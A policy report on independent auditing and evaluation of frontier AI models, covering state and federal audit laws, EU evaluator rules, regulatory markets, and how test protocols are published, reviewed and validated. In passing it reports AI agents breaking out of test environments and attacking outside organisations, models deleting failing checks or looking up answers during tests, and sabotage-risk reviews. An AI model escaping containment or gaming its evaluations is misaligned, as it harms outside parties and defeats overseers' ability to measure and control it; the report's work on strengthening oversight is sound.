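A California law already requires large developers to publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. Before passing the law in 2025, the legislature dropped a requirement that developers hire an outside auditor each year to check their compliance. By July 2026 the state had not enacted an independent audit requirement for AI, according to *SB 813* (2026), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a hearing on that bill.

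Illinois kept the audit requirement in SB 315. The committee describes the bill as largely a copy of California's framework law, with the addition that developers earning more than $500 million a year must hire third parties for an annual compliance audit. The legislature passed it in May 2026 with public support from OpenAI and Anthropic. By September, CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) listed Illinois among the states with a law like California's.

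The auditor gets access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit. Its report must assess whether the developer "substantially complied", explain any material deviations, evaluate internal controls and describe the method used. The report also lists the people involved and their conflicts of interest, and the lead auditor signs it. The attorney general and the state's emergency management agency may see the full report.

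An audit like this checks whether a developer followed its own framework, which is different from testing the model. Suppose the framework promises to run a simulated network attack before each release and to restrict access if the model completes it. The auditor can confirm from logs and minutes that the developer ran the test on the version it released, that the right people saw the score, and that the developer restricted access if required. If so, the developer passes, even if its staff gave the model too few tokens to show what it could do. An outside evaluator who ran the attack with more tokens might find that the same model succeeds, which the minutes would not show.

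Conversely, a developer could fail the audit by skipping a required sign-off on a model that turns out to be harmless. That failure would still matter, because a company that skips steps on a harmless model may skip them on a dangerous one.

Checking compliance with a framework and testing a model require different people. Compliance checks resemble the management-system audits that firms already conduct under ISO/IEC 42001, while testing a model is laboratory work. The two jobs overlap when a developer's framework includes commitments about quality. For example, an auditor must know what good elicitation looks like to judge whether a developer kept a promise to elicit its model's full ability. A reader of an Illinois audit should therefore check whether anyone on the listed team has run elicitation tests.

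### Licences combined with a duty to hire

In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend stronger rules after AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken out of test environments and attacked outside organisations. Two years earlier, he had vetoed a bill with mandatory outside audits. He now asked the agencies how to require external safety evaluators at AI companies and how to have the companies' frameworks independently verified. The Illinois law separates these two jobs. Newsom also told the agencies to speed up SB 813 and AB 1405.

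Newsom released the recommendations on 18 November. Random Lengths News, a local newspaper, reports that they call for the state to set baseline standards and for independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that licensed IVOs would turn the standards into test procedures, assess models continually and give regulators unredacted findings. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* adds that the state could revoke the licence of an IVO that lacked independence or technical expertise, and that officials should consider assigning IVOs to developers.

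This would fill the main gaps in SB 813, under which developers can ignore IVOs and the state learns nothing about individual models. It would also make the designation criteria that the agency is now writing more important. A weak IVO admitted under the present law misleads a few buyers, but under a compulsory scheme its opinion could decide whether a dangerous model is properly examined. The recommendations have no legal force until the legislature acts on them, and it was due to return on 7 December.

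The federal proposals have a similar design. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. According to the Assembly committee, the draft would have a federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation license IVOs, set their qualifications and conflict-of-interest rules, and discipline those that broke the rules. Large frontier developers would have to retain a licensed IVO twice a year and give it unredacted records and access to staff. The IVO would check compliance and also judge whether the developer's framework and safeguards were adequate, so it could object to a weak commitment even if the developer had met it. The center would receive the results and could refer problems to the Attorney General.

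The FRONTIER Act would also require developers to retain licensed IVOs. Neither proposal had become law at the time of the California announcement, when Newsom was still complaining about the lack of federal rules. The White House accord on outside evaluators is voluntary, NPR reported, and creates no licence.

A body outside government could also license evaluators. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a separate body that would accredit and fund evaluators, because AI companies currently produce the evaluations themselves or choose the vendors who do. This body would resemble the accreditation bodies of the ISO/IEC system, except that those do not pay the laboratories they accredit.

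### Europe's conditions for evaluators

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce their systemic risks, meaning risks large enough to affect the whole EU market. A code of practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a recognised way to comply. The code specifies when independent assessments are required (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025, *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*).

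A developer that signs the code's safety chapter agrees to use independent external evaluators in addition to its own staff. These evaluators must have significant expertise in the particular risk and experience of testing models, maintain adequate information security, and agree to protect commercial secrets. The developer chooses the evaluators and explains the choice in a report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The code creates no examination, register or licence for evaluators, so the AI Office reviews each developer's choice separately.

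The code allows two exceptions. A developer may do without an outside evaluator if its model is at least as safe as a comparable one that has already been through the process, or if it has searched early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody qualified. Under the second exception, a shortage of evaluators can exempt developers from using one. If the AI Office interpreted "significant expertise" very strictly, the evaluators who qualified would be better, but more developers could truthfully report that they had found none. A developer could also offer unattractive terms and then report that nobody suitable had applied, so the AI Office would need to check the terms of the call as well as the response.

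The AI Act also allows evaluations by people the developer did not choose. The Commission can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, including members of a scientific panel chosen for their expertise and independence from AI companies, and it can demand access to the model for this purpose. This is a power to investigate, however, and the Commission would not ordinarily use it on every release.

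### Regulatory markets

The licensed IVO comes from an idea in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2019), by Jack Clark, then at OpenAI and later a co-founder of Anthropic, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield. They proposed it because they thought governments lacked the skill to write detailed technical rules for AI and could not revise them quickly enough, while companies that regulate themselves had too little reason to be strict.

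In their scheme, the government decides what outcome it wants, such as a maximum accident rate for a kind of system. Private firms apply for licences to act as regulators and must show that their methods would achieve that outcome. Every company in the scheme must hire a licensed regulator but can choose which one. The regulators compete to find cheaper and better ways of reaching the target, for example by monitoring systems automatically where a rival relies on paperwork. The government checks whether each regulator's clients are meeting the target and withdraws the licence of any regulator that falls short.

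An ordinary accreditation body checks whether a laboratory uses sound methods competently and leaves the safety of the laboratory's clients to others. In a regulatory market, by contrast, a government could let licensed firms use any method, provided the outcomes were good. This flexibility depends on the government being able to observe the outcomes.

A government can often judge a licensed firm by outcomes when the harms are common, but rare catastrophes provide too little data. Suppose the government tolerates one catastrophe per 1,000 model-years, where a model-year is one model in service for a year, and a licensed firm oversees 20 models for five years, or 100 model-years. If the firm were ten times worse than the government allows, its clients would have one catastrophe on average in that time, but there would still be a 37% chance of none (e⁻¹, assuming that catastrophes occur independently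 and at a constant rate). A firm exactly at the limit would have a 90% chance of none. Five years without a catastrophe would therefore do little to distinguish the two firms, and the government could hardly wait for a catastrophe to do so.

The government would have to judge the firms by something more frequent than catastrophes, such as near misses or how well their clients' models did on tests the government ran itself. Someone would then have to show that this substitute predicts catastrophe, and the government would need much of the technical skill the scheme was meant to make unnecessary. Competition can also reward leniency, as it did among credit-rating agencies.

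SB 813 began as something close to a regulatory market. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) preserves summaries of the bill's successive versions. Under a 2025 version, the attorney general would have designated private bodies for renewable three-year terms, based on their plans for keeping risks acceptably low. These bodies would have certified models and withdrawn certificates from those that fell short. LawAI's account of the bill describes roughly the same arrangement. At first, a certificate would have been a defence against liability for personal injury or property damage. A later version weakened this to a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which an injured person could rebut.

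In early 2026, legislators removed the attorney general's role and the legal protection and put a state commission in charge. In August they dropped the commission too. The final bill was much milder. It passed the Assembly by 67 votes to 6 (LegiScan, *CA SB813*, 2026).

Hadfield was one of four outside experts who advised on the November recommendations, which revive part of the original division of labour, in which the state sets standards and licensed IVOs work out how to test for them. Having officials assign the IVOs, as suggested, would break with the market idea, since an IVO that cannot lose a client to a competitor has less reason to improve its methods, though it also has less reason to please the client.

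### Whether certification has to come first

The California Chamber of Commerce and three technology trade associations opposed AB 1405. In a letter quoted by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, they argued that an auditor, as well as being a third party, should hold a certification of its expertise, face legal consequences for misconduct, have a duty of confidentiality and work to clear standards that courts and shareholders can rely on. They called the current AI auditing profession "virtually non-existent".

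Their concern is reasonable, because a bad audit can do more harm than no audit if people act on it, and a developer that opens its records to an incompetent firm also risks a leak. But the requirements they list closely fit accountants, whose profession already has licences, disciplinary boards and auditing standards. If applied strictly today, these requirements would admit large accounting firms and exclude most of the small specialist organisations that know how to test a frontier model.

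The committee instead concluded from the letter that the lack of rules about who may audit, and to what standard, was the main obstacle to requiring audits in California, and that the legislature should remove it. On this reading, the associations' objections described what SB 813 needed to provide. Two of the four signatories also objected to that bill. TechNet opposed it, arguing that developers could face conflicting definitions of good practice because Ohio and Connecticut were developing different schemes. The Chamber said it would oppose the bill unless it was amended.

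The Chamber objected to who would write the standards. The July version gave the task to a seven-member commission, and the Chamber doubted that any seven people could know enough about health care, finance, infrastructure and every other field that uses AI. It pointed out that established standards organisations bring together thousands of specialists over many years. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, replied in effect that a standing commission could at least keep its standards current, while technical rules written into a statute might be obsolete before they came into force.

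The Chamber largely won this point. The enacted law has no commission, and the agency draws on existing standards and the advice of working groups to decide who qualifies. However, thousands of specialists meeting over many years produce broad agreement on standards, but a frontier model may be obsolete before they finish. The agency has little to draw on where no suitable standard exists yet, which is most likely in fields such as frontier cyber and biological testing.

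Anthropic would mandate evaluation before licensing evaluators. In 2024 it argued that nobody yet knew what standards a testing regime should use and that the way to learn was to build a prototype. By June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted compulsory third-party testing of powerful models for four kinds of risk: cyberattack, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. The policy framework the company released at the same time would require developers to engage a qualified independent evaluator within six months of a law's enactment. The evaluator would publish a review of the developer's risk report and say where it disagreed. In the framework, licensing is only an option for the government to explore, alongside published standards and public or pooled funding for evaluators.

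Six months is much shorter than California's timelines, which are nearly 16 months from enactment under SB 813 and nearly 28 under AB 1405, unless the state speeds them up. Anthropic's enthusiasm calls for some caution, because a large developer can afford an evaluator more easily than a smaller competitor can. Its proposal does have an advantage over requiring certification first, because published reviews would give a future licensing body a record of each evaluator's work to judge.

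Other industries have set up inspectors and standards both before and after checks became routine. Koivula and Tlaie recall that German boiler inspection began with an association founded by more than 20 entrepreneurs after a fatal explosion in 1865, before regular inspection was common practice. In American accounting, New York began licensing public accountants in 1896, and Congress required independent audits for companies selling securities to the public in 1933. The profession issued its first formal statement on auditing procedure only in 1939, after auditors had missed a large fraud at the drug company McKesson & Robbins. AI evaluators have neither licences nor detailed standards, so the accounting precedent supports the associations' call for some check on who does the work, but not their wish for settled standards before anyone has to be audited.

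When audits are compulsory, a developer that gains nothing from a demanding audit has a reason to seek the least demanding one the law accepts. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system of third-party assessment could overlook the most consequential causes of risk or do more to protect AI companies than the public. These failures are most likely where the law rewards certification. If an audit protects a developer from lawsuits, the developer has a reason to pay for a lenient auditor. The early versions of SB 813 offered such protection, so they needed very strong checks on who could certify.

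The amount of certification required should depend on what an audit is used for. If the findings only inform regulators and the public, a legislature can start with provisional conditions for evaluators, such as those in the EU code, and tighten them as it sees the evaluators' work. It should be much stricter before letting an evaluator's approval protect a company in court or clear a model for release. California's rule that an audit is relevant but not conclusive suits the present state of the field. But California does not require anyone to commission the audits that could lead to better standards, and Illinois may learn more from its first few rounds of imperfect audits.

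## How a test protocol is published, reviewed and repeated

Nobody needs a licence to publish a test protocol. An evaluator who publishes openly states what the test should show, writes the protocol, releases the code and scoring rules, submits them for review and lets other teams repeat the test. The evaluator then issues corrected versions and retires the test when it stops being useful. No single authority supervises this process, so evaluators can skip any step.

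### From a claim to a protocol

An evaluator should write down a specific claim before running anything, such as that the model, given access to a small office network without active defenders, can take control of it within 100 million tokens. "The model is dangerous" is too vague to test. France's national institute for AI evaluation advises evaluators with little time or money to ask first which decision the work will inform and which results would change the next step, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). A test isn't worth running if no result would change the next step.

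The claim also needs a condition that would prove it wrong. A developer that claims a model gives little help with virology should state before testing what score would overturn that claim. Otherwise it can explain away a high score.

Two documents set out most of what the protocol must then contain. The first is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, guidance that government bodies from nine countries and the European Union completed in July 2026. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, drew up the second, a checklist for reporting chemical and biological tests, after consulting 23 experts. Going by these two, a stranger who wants to repeat a test needs to know:

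- the claim, the ability being measured and what the test leaves out
- the number and type of tasks, with at least one example and a sample answer
- the exact model version, the company serving it and which safeguards were on
- the instructions, tools, token limit and other settings, such as temperature, which controls how much a model's answers vary
- how the evaluator improved the instructions, what it tried and discarded, and which tasks it practised on
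- the number of attempts at each task, and whether the score is an average or the best of several
- the scoring rules and, if an AI model did the grading, its version, its instructions and how often it agreed with human graders
- a point of comparison, such as expert scores, and how the evaluator recruited those experts
- the uncertainty in the result and how the evaluator calculated it
- the rule for interpreting the result
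- the version of the protocol and of the code

Some details of a test protocol that seem minor can change a finding. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, describe how OpenAI used a virology test made by SecureBio to compare two of its models, o1 and o3. OpenAI asked the models to pick one correct answer to each question, and both scored 59%. SecureBio later ran the harder version it recommends, in which a model must pick out every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% against 35% for o1. OpenAI had disclosed the format it used, and SecureBio had not yet published its recommendation. But a reader who saw only the first pair of scores would have thought that o3, the newer model, was no better at virology than o1.

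The method of calculating uncertainty matters for similar reasons. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) analysed the results of 22 models on three benchmarks and reports that its statistical model often measured uncertainty more precisely than current techniques do.

Releasing the code shows details that a written protocol leaves open, such as whether the answer "B, probably" counts as "B". Many evaluators use Inspect, a free toolkit that AISI released in May 2024. *BenchMarker* (2026) describes a test written in Inspect as having three parts: the task (the questions and answers), the solver (the AI system that attempts them) and the scorer (the rule for marking). Because the parts are separate, a second team can test a different model without changing the scoring.

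The code may still be of little use to someone without the machines to run it. A large agent test needs a secure place to run untrusted code, a way to manage and audit calls to the model, and a lot of computing power. UK AISI's *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook* gives this as the reason AISI also published the methods behind its infrastructure. The playbook saves other teams design work, but they still have to pay for their own computers.

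### Who reviews the method

Outsiders now review evaluation methods and results in at least four ways. Inspect Evals, in the second row below, is a public collection of tests written for Inspect.

| Review | Who reviews | What they see | How long it takes | What happens to objections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academic conference | A few anonymous researchers | The paper, plus any code and appendices | Usually several months | The authors reply, and the conference accepts or rejects the paper |
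| Inspect Evals, original route | A project maintainer | The code and its documentation | A few days for the maintainer's check | The contributor fixes the code until the maintainer is satisfied |
| Public comment on a NIST draft | Anyone | The draft text | About 60 days | NIST considers them but need not adopt them |
| Outside review of a developer's risk report | An evaluator or independent researchers | The report, sometimes with confidential evidence | No standard period | The reviewer can publish a disagreement, and the developer decides what to change |

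Conference reviewers can judge whether a method makes sense, but they seldom see it in use. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026), published at a computing conference in June, provides an open protocol for outside assessments, with interview questions, a rubric for rating the system and a template for the report. The team tried it on a document-tagging tool at a private company and a tool for allocating housing assistance at a public agency, then interviewed six experts. That is more testing than many proposals get, but the same team wrote and applied the protocol, so the trial doesn't show that independent evaluators would reach the same findings. Conferences don't expect reviewers to check this by repeating the assessments themselves.

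Code review examines the test more directly than reviewing the paper does, because a reviewer can find a faulty scorer even when the paper describes it well. AISI launched Inspect Evals with Arcadia Impact and the Vector Institute (Allaire, *Announcing Inspect Evals*). Contributors use the Inspect Evals *Evaluation Checklist* to check whether the test's name, data and scoring match what it claims to measure. A maintainer then reviews the code and either asks for fixes or adds the test to the collection.

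The project has since narrowed that route. According to Inspect Evals' *Technical Contribution Guide*, it no longer accepts code for new tests, and authors instead list their own versions in a register. *inspect-evals*, by Generality Labs, the London non-profit that maintains the project, adds that only pre-approved contributors may now change the collection's code, while everyone else reports problems and uploads logs that demonstrate them. A test described as "in Inspect Evals" may therefore have been reviewed by a maintainer or only listed in the register, and a buyer should ask which. Abbas, Waggoner and Olive (2025), in *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository*, had already found that maintaining such a collection demands statistical rigour and specialised infrastructure beyond ordinary software development, which may be one reason open code review is hard to sustain.

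NIST's public comment periods attract a wider range of people than most conference panels do. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on a draft, AI 800-2, between 30 January and 31 March 2026. Civil rights groups sent a *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), and Princeton researchers who study the reliability of AI agents sent a *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026). NIST did not plan to publish the comments, so outsiders will struggle to tell which objections it rejected unless commenters publish their own letters, as these two groups did.

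The reviewer of a risk report looks at the conclusion about a particular model as well as the method. In 2025, the non-profit evaluator METR reviewed Anthropic's pilot report on the risk of sabotage by its models. METR agreed with the overall conclusion but criticised some of the argument and evidence. Anthropic's proposed legislation would make published reviews like this compulsory. Reed and his co-authors did a more limited review using only public reports. Two analysts assessed most tests separately, all three authors settled the differences, and the companies' safety teams could object before the assessment became final.

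### Guidance for the second team

The Network wrote its July guidance for outside evaluators who run existing automated tests, in which a program or another AI model grades the answers. The guidance does not explain how to build a new test or interpret a result. It also leaves out attacks on a model's safeguards, studies of whether a model helps people do harmful tasks, and most problems specific to testing agents. Someone repeating AISI's network attack could still use much of the advice but would need other guidance for the rest.

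An evaluator first surveys the available benchmarks and inspects some questions by hand. It should reject any benchmark on which leading models all score too highly to be told apart, and consider whether a model may have seen the answers in training. It should also consider whether automatic grading is sensible, because automation can push evaluators towards testing whatever a machine can easily mark.

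For comparisons between models, the Network wants identical scoring but lets the instructions vary, because a model that does badly with one prompt might do better with another. A proficiency test meant to catch errors in running a test fixes the instructions too.

The Network's most specific advice is to tune prompts on one set of questions and calculate the final score on another. An evaluator who rewrites a prompt until the score rises, and then reports that score, has partly fitted the prompt to the questions used to test it. The Network calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. It suggests setting aside two to five questions for early exploration, using 70–80% to improve the prompts, and reserving 20–30% for the final score. The groups must not overlap, and the evaluator should not look at the final group while tuning.

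This protection makes the final score less precise. If an evaluator holds back a quarter of a 200-question benchmark, the final score is based on 50 questions. For a model that answers half of them correctly, the standard error is about 7 percentage points, compared with 3.5 if all 200 had counted. The Network describes its percentages as a rule of thumb and says the absolute number of questions usually matters more, so an evaluator with a large benchmark can reserve a bigger share for the final score.

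The evaluator should start with small runs to catch mistakes before the full evaluation, and keep complete logs from the model and the grader that identify the model version, provider, settings and exact code version. Even at temperature zero, the same prompt can produce different answers because of how the provider processes requests. Someone also has to read transcripts, because a model may search for the answers online or delete a check that its work is failing, and an average score won't reveal either. If another AI model scans the transcripts for cheating, people should check a sample of its findings.

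A provider may also serve a compressed or wrongly configured copy of the model. To catch this, the Network recommends comparing early results with the developer's published scores and investigating large gaps. This check is useful, but it can bias a replication toward the developer's score if the team looks for mistakes only when the scores differ. The team should look just as carefully when they match.

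The Network leaves open which steps a poorly funded evaluator should put first. Its members plan further guidance, with particular attention to agents.

### What happens when institutes test together

Members of the Network have published three joint exercises. The American, British and Singaporean institutes ran a pilot in November 2024. In February 2025, a larger group tested models in several languages and on cybersecurity. A third exercise, in July 2025, dealt with agents. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (November 2026) found no later published exercise.

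The agent exercise involved nine bodies, from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Kenya, South Korea and the UK. The United States did not take part. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) reports that Singapore led the tests of fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK led the cybersecurity tests. The fraud and leak tests covered nine languages and measured the pass rate, which is how often the agent behaved acceptably, and the discrepancy rate, which is how often AI judges disagreed with human ones. The discrepancy rate is needed to interpret the pass rate, because a judge that misses bad behaviour in one language will make agents look safer in that language than they are.

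The institutes said they were more interested in problems of method than in scores. Measuring how far institutes disagree would need a different design. When each team works in its own language, a gap between two scores could come from the language, the translation, the judge or the tester. To isolate the tester's effect, every institute would have to run the same test on the same model in one shared language before testing in its own.

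Few published results can be checked against another tester's, and those that can sometimes disagree. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) covers about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. For 98.2% of the model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result. In 181 cases, several organisations had reported on the same metric, and their scores differed by more than a 5% threshold in 94 of them. That proportion depends heavily on what counts as a comparison, and falls to 7.2% across all pairs with more than one reporter. Some of the differences will be due to chance, because the threshold does not account for sample size.

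### New versions and retirement

Repeating a test reveals faults in its protocol, so the protocol needs version numbers to track corrections. The Network suggests the system common in software, where a change from version 1.0.0 to 1.0.1 means a bug fix, to 1.1.0 an addition, and to 2.0.0 a significant change to the design. Scores may not be comparable even after a bug fix, since correcting one line of a scorer can change every result. If the evaluator kept its full logs, it can rescore the old answers with the corrected scorer without paying to rerun the models.

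The owner of a test should announce when the test stops being useful and what has replaced it. OpenAI announced the retirement of two cyber tests, but such notices are hard to find in any central place. Reuel and colleagues included a field for whether a benchmark is current, deprecated or superseded, and it was empty for all 635 benchmarks. The field is new and voluntary, so the owners may not have noticed it. Even so, an evaluator choosing a public benchmark has to work out whether anyone still maintains it.

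### Why NIST's proposed standard prescribes no methods

A formal standard could give evaluators a shared protocol and accreditors something to check. NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025) outlines a preliminary text that the agency intends to develop with public input and then give to the organisations that write voluntary standards.

NIST leaves out specific methods mainly because they are changing too fast to standardise, and because evaluators have such different purposes and systems that no single method suits them all. For example, a supplier may need to show that a product matches a client's specification, while the client wants to know whether it works in the business, which requires a different test. NIST also points out that nobody can generally prove mathematically that a large model meets its specification, so many results will be probabilities that depend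 on the setting.

The standard would therefore define terms and help organisations set objectives, choose methods and explain their choices. Evaluators would document what they could and could not measure, how far the results generalise, how they might change over time and why the evaluators preferred one objective to another. An appendix would list current methods with their strengths and weaknesses. NIST took a similar approach in a later draft, AI 200-2. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes the draft as a four-stage way for organisations to build their own evaluations instead of relying on one-size-fits-all tests.

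A standard that lets laboratories choose their own methods avoids fixing a bad method in place for years, but two laboratories could both follow it and produce scores that nobody can compare. An accreditor could use the standard to check whether a laboratory chooses and documents its methods sensibly, but would also need a named protocol to check whether the laboratory can run a particular test.

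The process has not been quick, even though the standard leaves out the methods. NIST announced the project in March 2025 and took comments on the outline until 12 September. On 30 July 2026, NIST still listed the testing standard as a draft outline, although a companion text on documentation had reached its first full public draft. Once NIST finishes, an American committee must propose the text to the international ISO/IEC committee on AI, which may reject or rewrite it.

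The Frontier Model Forum (2025) asked NIST for separate guidance on advanced general-purpose AI. It contrasted such systems with a program that diagnoses pneumonia from X-rays. The X-ray program has a narrow range of inputs and well-understood risks, so an evaluator can specify the tests fairly easily. But nobody can list in advance everything a general-purpose model might do. The Forum wanted NIST to add an appendix on frontier testing, based on the Forum's technical reports and other sources.

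The Forum also asked NIST to distinguish models from the finished systems built on them, and to make clear whether the standard would cover formal checks of conformity. For biology and other specialised fields, it wanted clear procedures for involving experts with laboratory experience. The requests are sensible, but the Forum represents AI developers, and guidance based on its reports would give them a large say in how others test their models.

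Another request was for more attention to marginal risk, the risk a system adds beyond what people can already do with other tools. This comparison keeps evaluators from blaming a model for information available in any library. But it can mislead if they always compare a model with its latest rival. Each release might add only a little risk to the one before, so all of them would pass while the total risk kept growing.

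### How much published results leave out

A reporting checklist lets readers see what is missing from a report before they argue about what a score means. The STREAM checklist has 28 questions, but some are alternatives because tests graded by people need different details from tests graded by machine, which leaves 23 to score. Reed and his co-authors applied them to the chemical and biological tests in reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

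Of the 23 criteria, 16 were met at least partly by at least one report, and eight were met in full. Individual tests met fewer. The best-documented test in OpenAI's report met, at least partly, 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to it, compared with 11 of 23 for Anthropic's and 5 of 19 for Google DeepMind's. None of the three reports gave an example question, a full account of elicitation, or concrete conditions that would disprove its conclusions. An outsider needs the account of elicitation to repeat the test properly, and the conditions to tell what result would have changed the developer's conclusions.

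The reports date from spring 2025, before STREAM existed, so they show where developers started, not whether they later complied. All three assessors had helped create the checklist, but they published their reasons, so readers can challenge individual judgements.

Reuel and colleagues examined a much wider range of tests and found larger gaps. They split the published results into about 50,000 combinations of model, benchmark and metric, and 96.5% of these lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. The token limit was missing from 95.6% and the temperature from 93.9%. For tests of agents, no entry gave the evaluation plan or the limits on the run. When a developer and an outside evaluator both reported on the same model and benchmark, the developers' entries gave none of the basic settings, while the outside evaluators' entries gave 16.6% of them on average.

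These figures describe public databases and leaderboards, so a developer may have recorded a setting in a report that the collection missed. Much of the data comes through *Every Eval Ever* (2026), a shared format and public collection that lets evaluators store the settings with the score. Wider use of the format would close some of the gaps, but a complete entry would show only that the evaluator had documented the test, not that the test was good.

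### Objections to relying on openness

Peer review usually involves less checking than the name suggests. Conference reviewers rarely rerun an experiment, and people who comment on a NIST draft have no experiment to rerun. Cost alone can rule out rerunning tests of agents, since one attempt at AISI's simulated network may use 100 million tokens. Review before publication is therefore decent evidence that a method looks sound to informed readers, but weak evidence that the reported scores are right.

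Supporters of openness reply that criticism continues after publication. SecureBio's harder version of the virology test revealed a difference that the first format had hidden, and OpenAI repaired the public grader for a browser-security test after finding the grader unreliable. But both corrections came from well-resourced organisations with their own reasons to look closely. An equally serious fault in an obscure test may go unnoticed for years because nobody has a reason to use the test.

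A good protocol can also go unused. Reuel and colleagues acknowledge that evaluators have not widely adopted earlier documentation schemes that required them to fill in new forms. Their own system instead extracts information from existing sources and shows readers what is missing, but it does not give grades or enforce any standard. An organization with leverage has to enforce one. UK AISI's *Autonomous Systems Evaluation Standard*, for example, requires anyone submitting to the institute's collection of autonomy tests to build the test in Inspect and follow a set template. A large buyer could similarly refuse any result reported without its token limit, model version and scoring rules.

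Access is a harder problem, because an outsider can have the protocol and the code and still be unable to run the test. The developer may not offer the same version of the model, or may suspend the outsider's account because the test looks like an attack. Researchers may also fear being sued. At a 2024 workshop described in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024), Harley Geiger of the Hacking Policy Council said that existing legal protections cover security testing, and that the law needs to explicitly cover research on other problems, such as discrimination and harmful outputs. Deb Raji, who has audited AI systems, said auditors also lack protection against retaliation.

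Many speakers at the workshop supported "safe harbours" for outside evaluators. A legal safe harbour protects researchers who test in good faith from lawsuits. A technical one stops the company from closing their accounts for this testing. Both would need conditions, such as avoiding harm to users and reporting serious flaws privately first, because otherwise an attacker could claim to be a researcher.

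Reporting a flaw privately first is not always simple. Nicholas Carlini, then at Google DeepMind, told the workshop that when the flaw is in a model many companies build on, it isn't clear whom the researcher should tell. A developer's promise of safe harbour doesn't bind those companies, and the developer can withdraw it. A statute could cover the developer and the companies. But even a strong safe harbour only protects people testing a model they can already access, and a researcher who needs a copy without safeguards would still have to ask the developer for one.

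## Checking whether a test measures what it claims

A team with the protocol, the code and the right version of the model can reproduce a score exactly and still not know what it means. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* reports that the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit research group, ran OpenAI's GPT-5.4 on a widely used coding test and reproduced OpenAI's reported scores. OpenAI later estimated that about 30% of the tasks in that test were broken. The scores were reliable, in that two organisations got the same results, but they were poor evidence of how well the model could write software.

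### From a score to a risk

Concluding from a test score that a model is or isn't dangerous requires several assumptions. Suppose evaluators want to know whether an inexperienced criminal could use a model to take over a company's network, and they test it with a simulated attack, as AISI did with Mythos Preview. The simulation has to be a good substitute for a real attack, the model's attempts have to show what it can do, and the score and threshold have to capture what matters about those attempts. The few versions of the task in the test also have to represent the many others that evaluators could have written. If any of these assumptions is wrong, or if the model behaves differently in tests than it does elsewhere, the score doesn't support the conclusion.

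Psychologists developed the vocabulary for checking whether a test measures what it claims because they had to measure things that nobody can observe directly, such as personality. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) applies this vocabulary to tests of language models. Construct validity is the degree to which a score is evidence about what the evaluator wants to measure. A test of network attacks has content validity if its tasks cover all the important parts of an attack, and ecological validity if the simulated network resembles real ones. It has predictive validity if the score predicts what the model can do later in use. Convergent evidence comes from agreement with other tests of the same ability. Discriminant evidence comes from showing that the score does not just reflect something else, such as general programming skill.

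AISI uses convergent evidence in its own work. It treats quick automated tests as indicators whose results should correlate with those of slower methods, in which experts probe the model or people attempt a task with and without the model's help. It advises against making strong claims based on the automated tests alone.

### Tasks that stand in for the danger

A task can be difficult and well made but still measure the wrong thing. AISI found that a model's performance can vary greatly from one area of cybersecurity to another, so a low score in one area is weak evidence about the rest. If the concern is misuse by an inexperienced criminal, the simulated user's prompts should read as though a novice wrote them. AISI suggests taking them from recorded conversations with novices.

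Two systematic reviews indicate how often published tests have this problem. For the first, Bean and his colleagues began with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, published between 2018 and 2024. They used keyword searches, a language model and 29 expert reviewers to narrow these to 445 papers that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. About 78% defined what they were measuring, but the reviewers judged 47.8% of those definitions to be contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Researchers chose items only because the data were easy to obtain in 12.3% of cases, and partly for that reason in another 27.0%. Only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and 53.4% offered any evidence that the benchmark was valid.

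All 445 papers had passed peer review, so publication at a good conference doesn't show that anyone checked whether a test supports the conclusion drawn from it. But the review leaves out tests that companies and governments release without peer review, and most of the papers it covers concern general abilities rather than dangerous ones. The experts also agreed only moderately when two of them coded the same paper.

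*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 81% dealt only with known risks, using fixed prompts or other predetermined triggers. Most (79%) reduced safety to a pass or failure rate, and 68% used single exchanges with the model, although people usually hold longer conversations. Only 34% specified which risks they left out. The researchers coded the benchmarks by hand and describe the exact counts as indicative.

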